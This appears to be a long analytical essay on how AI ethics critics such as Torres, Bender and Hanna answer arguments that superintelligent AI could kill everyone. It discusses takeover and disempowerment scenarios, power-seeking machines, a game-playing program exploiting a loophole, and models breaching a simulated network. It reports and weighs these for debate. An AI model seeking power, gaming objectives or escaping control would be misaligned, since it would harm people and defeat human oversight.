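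Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the strongest reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that much about future AI is hard to foresee. But according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Games can be predictable in the same way. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, that within a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest. A spectator could have predicted who would win the next match without being able to predict the moves.

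The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact account of how AI would kill everyone. But a spectator can predict that the champion will win only because both players start with the same resources and nobody can change the rules. A champion with only a king left can't beat a child who has a queen. Whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity would likewise depend on what it could steal, buy or build, and on who would help it. That is the question behind Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment.

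Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book do not consider it settled whether AI could kill everyone. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's first explicit premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it at length. But a reviewer for Lawfare lists "Would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?" among three open questions that the two do not settle and perhaps cannot. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, finds them handicapped because the technology may work in ways nobody can foresee, and notes how often they resort to parables and science fiction. Torres had asked for an argument that would settle the question two years earlier, in a much shorter text.

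Torres could also have supported the objection better with evidence from earlier in the same essay than with Sagan's rule. To attack Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war, they cite a study in which three billion people survive a war between the United States and Russia. If two arsenals built for destruction would leave so many alive, killing everyone is very hard. This argument is limited, though, because nobody would be hunting the survivors after a nuclear war, whereas a machine that had already taken control could slowly kill everyone who remained.

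The standard Torres set has since become hard for anyone to meet. In a footnote to *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (2025), they dismiss a detailed catastrophe scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as mostly science fiction. They add that every further detail makes a story sound more believable but less likely to come true. That is correct, since a story with ten events can't be more probable than one of those events alone. But in 2023 Torres faulted those warning of extinction for having no convincing story, so their objections now rule out both vague warnings and detailed ones.

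Yudkowsky's side could reply by combining the chances of many routes. If there were ten independent ways for a machine to overpower people, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Someone who finds each route implausible may therefore still have reason to worry about all of them together. Torres never addresses this reply, and Yudkowsky's side would still have to show that there are ten routes, that each has at least a 1 per cent chance of working, and that the same obstacle wouldn't block them all.

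### Technology as magic

Torres expects people who think AI could kill everyone to cite the writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. They would argue that a Neanderthal brought to the present could not understand surgery or satellite navigation, and that a superintelligence might likewise kill us by means we can't imagine. On this view, our failure to imagine those means would not prove that a superintelligence couldn't kill us.

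Torres objects that if the machine is beyond our comprehension, then so are its reasons, and the arguments that it would try to kill us also come from human minds. A dog can't predict what its owner will do by extrapolating from what a dog would do. Once people invoke magic, "anything goes", and the machine may or may not destroy us. Torres concludes that the worry isn't based on anything intelligible.

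Yudkowsky and Soares's side can reply that people can predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A dog doesn't know why its owner goes to work, but it quickly learns that the owner decides when the door opens. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* describes their book's example of the Aztecs, who could not understand the threat from Spanish ships until it was too late, and calls this an "argument from ignorance". But the Spanish conquered Mexico with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, as well as steel and gunpowder. Norse settlers had reached North America about five centuries earlier with ships and iron weapons, and they left again. How often people with unfamiliar technology win matters more than whether their victims could have understood it.

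Torres's point about our ignorance somewhat weakens confident versions of the warning. Yudkowsky has put the probability that a superintelligence kills us all above 95 per cent. Anyone that sure must know a good deal about what such a machine would want, and so can't also say that its mind would be beyond our understanding. Someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent can accept nearly everything Torres says about how little we know.

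If nobody can say anything meaningful about a superintelligence, nobody can say that it would be harmless either, and a company that builds one is still taking a risk. Torres had made this argument in the *Washington Post* a year earlier. They described a program that won an Atari game through a loophole no human player is believed to have found, and asked how we could be confident about a machine far more intelligent than us if we can't anticipate programs that play children's games. They wrote that researchers who dismissed the danger might be right, but couldn't predict the future any better than Torres could. In 2022 Torres treated our ignorance as a reason for governments to step in, but in 2023 they treated it as a reason for silence, and didn't explain why the burden of proof had moved from the builders to the people who want them to stop.

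A later essay on a Social Science Research Council website repeats the comparison with magic, calling the superintelligence that doomers imagine "a quasi-magical entity".

### Pascal's mugging

The second reply Torres expects is based on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. The other side might say that even if the scenarios are very unlikely, the death of everyone is so bad that we should still take them seriously.

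Torres replies with a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. A man asks you for $5 and says that if you refuse, he will torture trillions of people in a parallel universe. He is almost certainly lying, but you can't be sure. Say he threatens ten trillion people and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected number of victims is then 10¹³ × 10⁻⁹, or 10,000, and $5 seems worth paying. If you lower the probability, he can raise the number of victims. A rule that always makes you pay must be a bad rule. Torres adds that the same reasoning would give you a reason never to sneeze again if somebody told you your next sneeze would blow up the universe.

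The puzzle is a serious problem for arguments that use Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future people. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by only one chance in 10⁴⁰ still saves an expected 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. With numbers that large, almost any warning of extinction outweighs almost any present need, and Torres is right to distrust such numbers.

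But Torres names nobody who defends the AI warning in this way, writing only that doomers "might say" it. Published estimates support Brennan's point that the worry doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Torres's 2025 paper cites two of them on its first page, Yudkowsky's and that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton, who suggested a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and later said he thought the risk was above 50 per cent. These figures are all far higher than one in a billion, and acting on a one-in-ten chance of death is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

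A defender of Torres can say that Ord and Hinton had no basis for these numbers and that the true probability is tiny. That defence depends entirely on the first objection. If nobody has a plausible account of how a machine could kill everyone, the probability may be tiny, and it would be foolish to defend the warning by multiplying that probability by enormous stakes. If there is a plausible account, the probability isn't tiny and the puzzle doesn't apply. Pascal's mugging therefore adds nothing to the case against the warning, though it rules out one bad defence of it.

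### Why extinction would be bad

Torres's 2025 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics* describes a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week by means nobody understands. Torres says they don't endorse the scenario and remain "quite skeptical" of the doomer position, but they set plausibility aside to ask what exactly would be bad about such an outcome.

Torres sorts views on whether human extinction would be bad into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, which include longtermism, the absence of all future people and their achievements is an additional loss, perhaps a vastly greater one. Pro-extinctionists think a world without us would be better, although nearly all of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about. In the best-known test case, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared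 peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much larger than the difference between the first and the second. An equivalence theorist thinks the third is worse than the second only because more people die. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and says its supporters can still have very strong reasons to prevent extinction, because the deaths of more than eight billion people would be so horrendous.

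The paper weakens the claim that nobody has described a way for a machine to kill everyone. Torres calls one route "slightly more plausible" than persuading everybody to stop having children. The machine attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while undermining finance, farming and government, and the resulting collapse kills the survivors. That is a low standard, and Torres remains a sceptic. Still, the scenario does not depend on diamond-like bacteria, and it resembles the attacks through laboratories and satellites that Torres described in 2017.

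### Extinction by design

By autumn 2026 Torres was warning of extinction again, now mainly from machines that do what their makers want. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) tells journalists that if the companies build a superintelligence that shares the TESCREAL worldview, our species will probably die out, and that the worldview is an immediate danger. As evidence, Torres mostly cites what powerful people say they want. Elon Musk, for example, had written in October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a fine result for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start up the next one.

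In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe includes the failure to reach a posthuman utopia, and Torres says alignment means making sure that AI doesn't cause such a catastrophe. On this reasoning, an aligned AI is one that delivers the utopia, and our species has no lasting place in it. The conclusion follows if everyone in the field uses Bostrom's definition, but Carlsmith's premise about alignment concerns only machines that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. A researcher can want to prevent that without having any view about posthumans. Torres limits the charge to the field as its founders conceived it.

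The new warning shares premises with the old one. It requires that people can build a superintelligence and that the machines, or the posthumans they help to create, could replace all of humanity. Torres might say that people could disappear gradually without being killed, which would be easier to explain than a sudden massacre. But in 2023 Torres asked the other side for a plausible account of how everyone dies, and it is now fair to ask the same of Torres.

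In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) criticises opponents who imagine a happy handover of power to virtuous machines without thinking about how it would happen. Torres writes that of some 8.3 billion people alive, approximately 8.3 billion don't want it. They cite no survey, but the point about resistance is a good one, and it applies equally to Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment. A machine that sought power against our wishes would face the same resistance, which may be a better reason to doubt the original extinction claim than any of the three Torres gave in 2023.

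In November 2026 Torres was founding an institute to oppose the TESCREAL worldview and looking for money to run it. They hoped to reach young progressives who had just won seats in the US Congress.

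## Emily Bender's writing and The AI Con

Torres has changed their mind more than once about whether AI could kill everyone, but Emily Bender has held much the same view since before ChatGPT. Her view starts from a claim about what language models are. If that claim is true and also applies to future systems, the extinction argument fails at its first step. She is therefore the most likely of the core texts' authors to have a real argument against one of its premises.

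### The parrots and the octopus

Most of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper is about money, energy and data. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They point out that developers who filter web pages with a list of some 400 "bad words" also exclude much writing by LGBTQ people. Their examples of harm come from software already in use. Israeli police, for instance, arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper does not mention human extinction or machines escaping human control.

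In a page or two, Bender and colleagues give two reasons for saying that language models do not understand language. The first comes from experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from comprehension tests and showed that models had relied on them to score well. The second is theoretical. Language pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings, and a language model learns from the forms alone, so it stitches words together "without any reference to meaning".

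The theoretical reason comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Weil, who profiled Bender for *New York* magazine, calls it "the octopus paper". Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intended. They argue that a learner who sees only expressions has nothing from which to learn those intentions.

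They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and after a while it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can offer only vague praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice to give.

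In slides for a talk on language models in medicine, Bender supports the point by noting that babies need interaction to learn a language and that hearing it on television or radio is not enough.

### What a machine without understanding could still do

Bender and her colleagues deny that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". This challenges Carlsmith's premise about feasibility, because the dangerous systems he describes plan using a good model of the world. If Bender and her colleagues are right, making language models larger will never produce such a system, though people might still build one by other means.

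"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that text from a language model isn't grounded in communicative intent or any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to think that a language model has no intention to communicate, but it doesn't show that it lacks a model of the world. A weather forecasting program has no intention to communicate either, but it contains a detailed model of the atmosphere.

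A machine can also be formidable without understanding language. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists programs that calculate good moves in Go among the technologies people call AI. Such programs have beaten the best human players, and predicting who will win does not require settling what the programs understand.

The octopus story is persuasive because the octopus fails at something that matters, helping an islander who faces a bear. Suppose instead that whenever an islander asked for help with a new problem, it sent instructions that worked. A critic could then say that the octopus understood after all, in which case form was enough to learn from and Bender and Koller are wrong. Or she could say that it still didn't understand, because there was no intention behind its messages. But then the lack of understanding makes no difference to what the octopus can do, and an octopus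 that gives expert advice on weapons is dangerous whatever we call its state of mind.

Bender's claim that language models lack understanding can even support Carlsmith's premise about alignment. If understanding means working out what a speaker intends, a machine that lacks it may carry out an instruction in a way the speaker never wanted. If the machine can also plan, this is close to what people in AI safety fear. Her claim counts against the extinction argument only if a system that doesn't understand must also be incapable.

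### A description, not a hypothesis

In May 2026 Bender published a post called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She wrote that the phrase is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told *IEEE Spectrum* a month later that she had meant it for large language models that generate text, not for AI in general, and that it was not an insult. In a 2025 interview with four education researchers, Bender, Costello and colleagues discussed it as a metaphor. Margaret Mitchell also published a 2026 post with a title denying that AI is a stochastic parrot. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 passage, Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

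An accurate description of how a system works can reveal little about what the system can do. "It predicts words from patterns in text" fits the weak language models of 2019 about as well as it fits much stronger ones trained the same way, so it can't be used to work out which of them could break into a bank. To answer the extinction argument, a critic has to add a hypothesis, such as that no system of this kind will ever plan well. Without such a hypothesis, new abilities can't refute the phrase, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument either.

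In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life). In her slides for the lecture, she wrote that the only thing such a model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next (Bender, 2024). Her claim about chance is a testable hypothesis.

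Other critics of AI prefer not to rely on claims about what the machines can't do. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) object both to people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and to people who drop their criticism whenever the models improve. They write that the issue is not whether the models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". On this view, criticism of present harms still holds when models do better on benchmarks, but a critic can no longer use the models' limits to argue that AI will never be powerful enough to be dangerous.

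### The proofs of 2026

If "by chance" means that a language model is right no more often than a lucky guesser, the claim is false. A guesser who gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time would get the whole proof right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

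Bender may have meant instead that nothing in the model aims at the truth, so it produces right and wrong answers in the same way. That could be true even if the model were almost always right. But her claim would then be about how the answers are produced, and it would give someone who fears what the system can do no reason to be less afraid.

Bender's best defence is that mathematics suits a machine that knows only form. A Lean proof is a string of symbols that can be checked without anything outside it. The octopus in her thought experiment might have learned algebra and still been no help with the bear. But computer code is also form, and code runs banks and power stations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network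 in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access, but hacking is on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power.

Bender could also say that such models no longer learn from text alone, since developers reward them for answers that turn out well. According to *“The AI Con” Con*, a hostile Substack review of her book with Hanna, the book discusses text prediction but ignores this later stage of training. Bender and Koller had allowed that a learner might acquire some meaning if its data included something besides form. Their argument may therefore still hold, but for a kind of system that companies have largely stopped selling.

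None of this shows that machines would seek power or could beat humanity. Even if it were certain that dangerous systems are possible, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise only from about 5 per cent to about 8.

### The *Scientific American* essay

The print version of Hanna and Bender's essay in Scientific American has 1,042 words, which sort by sentence as follows.

| Kind | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
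| Premise argument | 196 | 19% |
| Concept objection | 84 | 8% |
| Bare dismissal | 45 | 4% |
| Motive | 28 | 3% |
| Ideology | 0 | 0% |
| Hype | 66 | 6% |
| Present harms | 354 | 34% |
| Proposals | 117 | 11% |
| Other | 152 | 15% |
| Total | 1,042 | 100% |

The DAIR statement gave far more weight to charges about motive, ideology and hype than to arguments about the premises of existential risk claims. Here the arguments about premises get twice as many words as the charges, and longtermism is not mentioned.

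Hanna and Bender make their premise arguments in two passages. In the shorter one, which is 76 words long, they write that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason". They compare the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random answer to any question, but offer no evidence for the comparison.

In the other passage, of 120 words, they question the research behind claims that AI is becoming intelligent. They say much of it uses tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. OpenAI had reported that its systems could solve problems not found in their training data, but it would not release or even describe those data, so nobody could check. This is a good argument, and would be just as good against a researcher with nothing to sell. It also counts against the evidence in the pause letter, which cited the same OpenAI report.

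A hostile reader could classify the passage as a charge of hype, since it includes phrases like "junk science", which would leave 76 words of premise argument and 214 words of charges. If the Magic 8 Ball passage counts as a bare dismissal instead, the essay has 120 words of premise argument and 94 of charges, so it contains an argument by either count.

The argument about training data was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Nobody could have put a proof of VP ≠ VNP into the training data, because nobody had one. Models still draw heavily on what people have written. When a committee of experts accepted OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in November 2026, it complained that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). But the Magic 8 Ball comparison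 does not fit a program that combines other people's ideas into a result they could not reach.

In the essay, Hanna and Bender argue only about feasibility. They don't discuss whether a capable system would be hard to control or whether people could stop it.

### The plan of the book

Bender and Hanna (2025) write in *The AI Con* that they were working in late 2024, "from the inside" of what felt like the height of the bubble. The main text has seven chapters and 196 pages. The first chapter introduces hype, and the second is about "thinking machines". The next three, 96 pages in all, cover AI at work, in social services, and in art, journalism and science. Chapter 6, "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", runs from page 137 to page 162, which is 26 pages, or 13 per cent of the text. The last chapter is about resistance.

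The jacket of *The AI Con* includes the question "Is AI going to take over the world?" and gives the book's answer as "no". Because the book answers the question flatly instead of only changing the subject, it needs an argument about takeover.

Extinction also comes up on the first page, in an account of a meeting that Senator Schumer held in late 2023. He asked the guests for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna respond in a 137-word paragraph. They address whether the estimates are right in one 23-word sentence, where they call them "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". The rest is about how scientific the notation looks, how cartoonish the word "doom" is, and why powerful people enjoy imagining themselves as heroes.

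The spread from 0 to 90 suggests that the guests had little evidence, but a lack of evidence is no reason to favour a low number over a high one. Bender and Hanna then use "doom" in their own sense. They write that the probability of "techno-enabled doom" is very high for some citizens of Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because software had matched his driver's licence photo to a thief's. The case is a disgrace regardless of the chance of extinction.

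Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) a "ruse", though they concede that some of the people selling AI seem to believe their own marketing. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that arguing about executives' schemes cannot settle whether AI will kill us.

### The moves in chapter 6

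Reviewers' quotations and summaries, and Bender and Hanna's own account of the book, show the main arguments of chapter 6 but not how many words each one gets.

| Move | Kind | Bearing on Carlsmith's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters and doomers make the same mistake | Hype | Feasibility, if there is a reason to expect AI to stay weak |
| HAL and the paperclip machine are fake scenarios | Bare dismissal | None |
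| Climate change is the real threat | Present harms | None |
| Alignment wrongly assumes that AI is inevitable | Premise argument, concept objection | Feasibility, incentives |
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Premise argument | All, weakly |
| Longtermism comes from eugenics | Ideology | None |
| Most safety researchers are white men who claim to protect everyone | Motive | None |
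| Social justice researchers should not join forces with them | Proposal | None |

Boosters expect AI to bring abundance, and doomers expect it to bring catastrophe. The netwars piece *The AI Con* (2025) reports that Bender and Hanna see the two camps as "alternative sides of the same coin", an image they also used in an interview with KQED. A Scroll.in review describes both camps' faith in technology as almost religious. Wink (2026), in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, reads Bender and Hanna's book as arguing that most of the cheers and fears rest on an over-enthusiasm that "won't come to pass".

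The two camps do share the assumption that AI will become very powerful. If that assumption is false, both are wrong and work on alignment is unnecessary. But grouping the camps together gives no reason to think it false. The chapter's argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that AI will stay weak, which in turn depends on the claim about understanding.

Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. According to netwars, Bender and Hanna class this with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a fake scenario meant to frighten us. Bostrom's thought experiment isn't evidence that anything will happen, but he used it to show that a machine could kill people without disliking them. Bender and Hanna miss this when they write in chapter 1 of artificial minds "hell-bent"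 on turning us into paper clips. *“The AI Con” Con* quotes a similar mistake from chapter 6, where the doom scenario has machines becoming "sentient" enough to have their own preferences. The reviewer answers that a machine needn't be conscious to be dangerous, which is correct, at least for Carlsmith's argument.

In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, Bender and Hanna write that AI is not going to kill us all "but climate change might". They add that data centres are making the problem worse, that chip parts leach lasting chemicals into the ground, and that backup generators will make people in poor areas ill. All of this could be true and AI could still be dangerous, and a government that limited the building of data centres would reduce both risks. Their remark about climate change is also an extinction claim, and they give neither a probability nor an account of how everyone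 would die. The evidence on climate change is better, because scientists have measured the warming and know what causes it, while nobody has measured anything comparable for rogue machines. But comparing two dangers doesn't show that one of them is unreal.

The passage on alignment, which *“The AI Con” Con* quotes, comes closest to a sustained argument against a premise. Bender and Hanna reject alignment research because they think it presupposes that AI development is inevitable, which they deny for four reasons. They argue that what companies now sell as AI does not work and doesn't help most people on earth, that nobody has a precise definition of AI, that there is no "solid evidence" that seventy years of research have been on a path towards it, and that tools for mass automation are not socially desirable.

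The argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't assume that AI is inevitable. Yudkowsky wants researchers to stop building it and believes that they can. People can also study how to make a machine safe without believing that anyone has to build it. If Bender and Hanna are right that the public can refuse AI, then refusal is a way to avoid the danger, and Yudkowsky would welcome it.

They do dispute feasibility when they discuss the path of research, where they ask believers to show that present work leads somewhere dangerous. That was a reasonable demand in 2024. AI systems have now proved old conjectures and broken into test networks, which is the sort of evidence these critics said was missing. In January 2026 Bender was still saying that stories of AI ending humanity are far from current reality, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).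 Carlsmith could agree, since his premises are about what people will have built by 2070.

The point about definitions is a concept objection, and Bender develops it in her 2026 article on the term "artificial intelligence". The proposal that introduced the term in the 1950s rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. She points out that the scientists who wrote it neither defended this conjecture nor defined their words. Showing that the conjecture is false would cast some doubt on the premise about feasibility, but pointing out that the scientists assumed it doesn't show that it is false. Carlsmith also asks only whether machines can outperform people at certain tasks.

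Hughey (2025), in *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes a passage from chapter 6 of the book that calls it "perverse" to ask people concerned with social justice to bring their work under the umbrella of AI safety. The passage describes the field as mostly white men in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who claim to safeguard everyone and therefore think their own concerns more important. It adds that joining forces with them would mean "constantly having to fight for the very validity of the issues", which would take time and money away from the issues themselves.

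This makes sense as a reply to Häggström and others who have asked the two communities to unite, since people may decline an alliance because they expect to lose their say in it. It also gives a reason to expect blind spots in the safety field, because people tend to notice the dangers that could reach them. But it has no bearing on whether the danger they noticed is real, as the same six premises would be just as strong if women in Nairobi had written them.

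### What reviewers made of it

Admirers of *The AI Con* mostly praise its wit and its account of present harms. Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, notes that the *Guardian* called it "refreshingly sarcastic". Eye, a design magazine, calls it "a plea for empathy", and Publishers Weekly calls it a "scathing takedown". Hughey, a professor of counselling, admired its 58 pages of notes and named chapter 6 among his favourites. He admitted that he had long been sceptical of the industry's claims and that his enthusiasm might be confirmation bias. His review does not discuss whether a very capable system could be controlled. Kirkus Reviews sums up the book's message as "The bots probably aren't going to kill you", which is more cautious than the jacket.

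Pirli (2026), in *CBR*, calls the book's position "uncompromisingly polemic" and observes that a polemic must be able to define what it opposes. Scroll.in credits the book with "immovable scepticism" and a clear explanation of how AI models work, but finds that the examples tend to blur together.

Critics of the book want more argument. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) concludes that it "falls short" of the objective and well-researched analysis the subject needs, though it credits Bender and Hanna with identifying real problems, among them the energy that data centres use and the loss of in-person mentoring. *“The AI Con” Con* is much harsher. It says that Bender and Hanna rarely saw the need to respond to objections, and that their only replies to the claim about rogue AI are a demand for extraordinary evidence and the complaint that nobody can define intelligence. That is not quite fair, because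 the review also quotes their point about the path of AI research. It also spends some space on ideology, beginning with a jibe about "peak woke". But it quotes chapter 6 at length, and nothing it quotes concerns whether a capable machine would seek power or whether people could stop one.

Two reviewers with opposite sympathies think the book has dated. *"The AI Con" Con* describes the book's picture of AI as accurate for about 2020. Reading and Walking's *32. Emily M. Bender & Alex Hanna, The AI Con* (2026), by a reader who dislikes generative AI and enjoyed the book, calls it "already a little out of date" because the economic and ecological damage seems to be worse than Bender and Hanna suggested. If both are right, AI's capabilities and harms have both grown faster than the book led readers to expect.

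## Other AI ethics writing of the same years

The same few people wrote the four core texts, so those texts alone can't show how AI ethics writers in general respond to claims about extinction. Other people criticised AGI and the warnings about it in the same years, in an open letter, academic papers, a policy report and popular books. A few critics also went through the extinction argument step by step, as the ethics writers could have done.

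### An open letter about who gets heard

In May 2023, the week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about "digital intelligence", Gebru and fifteen other women and non-binary people wrote to news media and policymakers. Asked on CNN about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, Hinton had said her concerns were not as "existential" as his. In Coding Rights' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, the signatories reject the idea that "only wealthy white men" get to decide what counts as an existential threat. They ask journalists and officials to consult a wider range of experts, above all people from the communities that technology harms most.

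In 73 of the letter's 647 words, the signatories give "existential" their own meaning. They write that the risks are already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and for people whom biased software shuts out of financial services. Only one sentence, of 17 words, bears on whether Hinton's warning is true. In it, the signatories dismiss the warning without argument, writing that they discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction".

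Most of the letter is about present harms and who gets heard. Hinton invited this reply by comparing the two concerns. But the new meaning of "existential" doesn't settle the comparison. Even if the word covers both the loss of a bank account and the death of everyone, people still have to ask which danger is worse and how likely each is.

### Two papers on what AGI means

*Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 academic conference paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, compares definitions of AGI and human-level AI and finds that they conflict. OpenAI's definition is about economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman suggested testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. A system could meet any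 one of these definitions and fail the others.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart attribute this to intelligence being what philosophers call a thick concept. Calling someone intelligent both describes how she behaves and praises it, so every definition contains a judgement about which abilities matter. They develop this concept objection in far more detail than Bender, Gebru, Hanna or Torres do in the core texts. It has little effect on Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on the term AGI. They mention extinction mainly in an aside about "so-called 'existential risk'", where they point out that people who fear it most may want a different definition of AGI from people who worry about present harms.

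They do discuss one idea that the extinction argument depends on, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might therefore have making paperclips as its only goal. They reply that this follows from one way of defining intelligence. They say we could instead define it to include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and build machines that can question the goals we give them.

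This is an interesting proposal about what to build, but it doesn't show that Bostrom's machine is impossible. A machine that planned brilliantly, but only to make paperclips, would not count as intelligent under the wider definition, yet it would be just as dangerous. People in AI safety would also worry that a machine able to reject its makers' goals might reject the good ones.

A year later, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) took the same criticism to computer scientists in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, people who share the term wrongly assume they share a goal, and a vague goal leads to experiments that nobody could count as failures. Under "Generality Debt", the paper repeats Gebru and Torres's point that engineers can't properly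 test a system meant to do everything, but omits their discussion of the history of eugenics.

The paper has no passage on extinction. The closest it comes is a remark that the vagueness of AGI lets people "project utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto it to support their calls for power and resources. This is an accusation of self-interested hype, and it applies equally to optimists and pessimists.

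Two of the sixteen co-authors had commented on the pause letter in 2023. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the DAIR statement. Shiri Dori-Hacohen's comments to Reuters showed that she takes existential risks seriously, although the paper doesn't mention them. A text's omission of extinction is therefore poor evidence of its authors' views on it.

### The AI Now Institute on "the argument to end all other arguments"

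The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, published a chapter on AGI in 2025. The chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its promise to justify almost any harm or expense. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had dismissed worries about data centres' energy use, arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. The chapter mostly argues that such claims benefit the companies that need investors to keep paying for larger models.

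One 127-word paragraph of the chapter deals with existential risk. According to the institute, the warnings make AI look all-powerful, encourage the United States to treat it as an arms race with China, and produce a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the institute writes that the people most vocal about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. These points all concern the effects of the warnings, and the paragraph touches on whether the warnings are true only in a parenthetical remark that AI systems are in reality flawed.

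The best of the chapter's premise arguments rests on a survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked nearly 500 AI researchers whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The survey easily passes the disinterested-person test. It counts only slightly against Carlsmith's premise about feasibility, because a researcher could doubt current methods and still expect somebody to find a better one long before 2070.

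The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. It was supposed to bring general advances in AI but did not meet its own goals. The institute notes that the program's backers, like today's companies, relied on more computing power and data.

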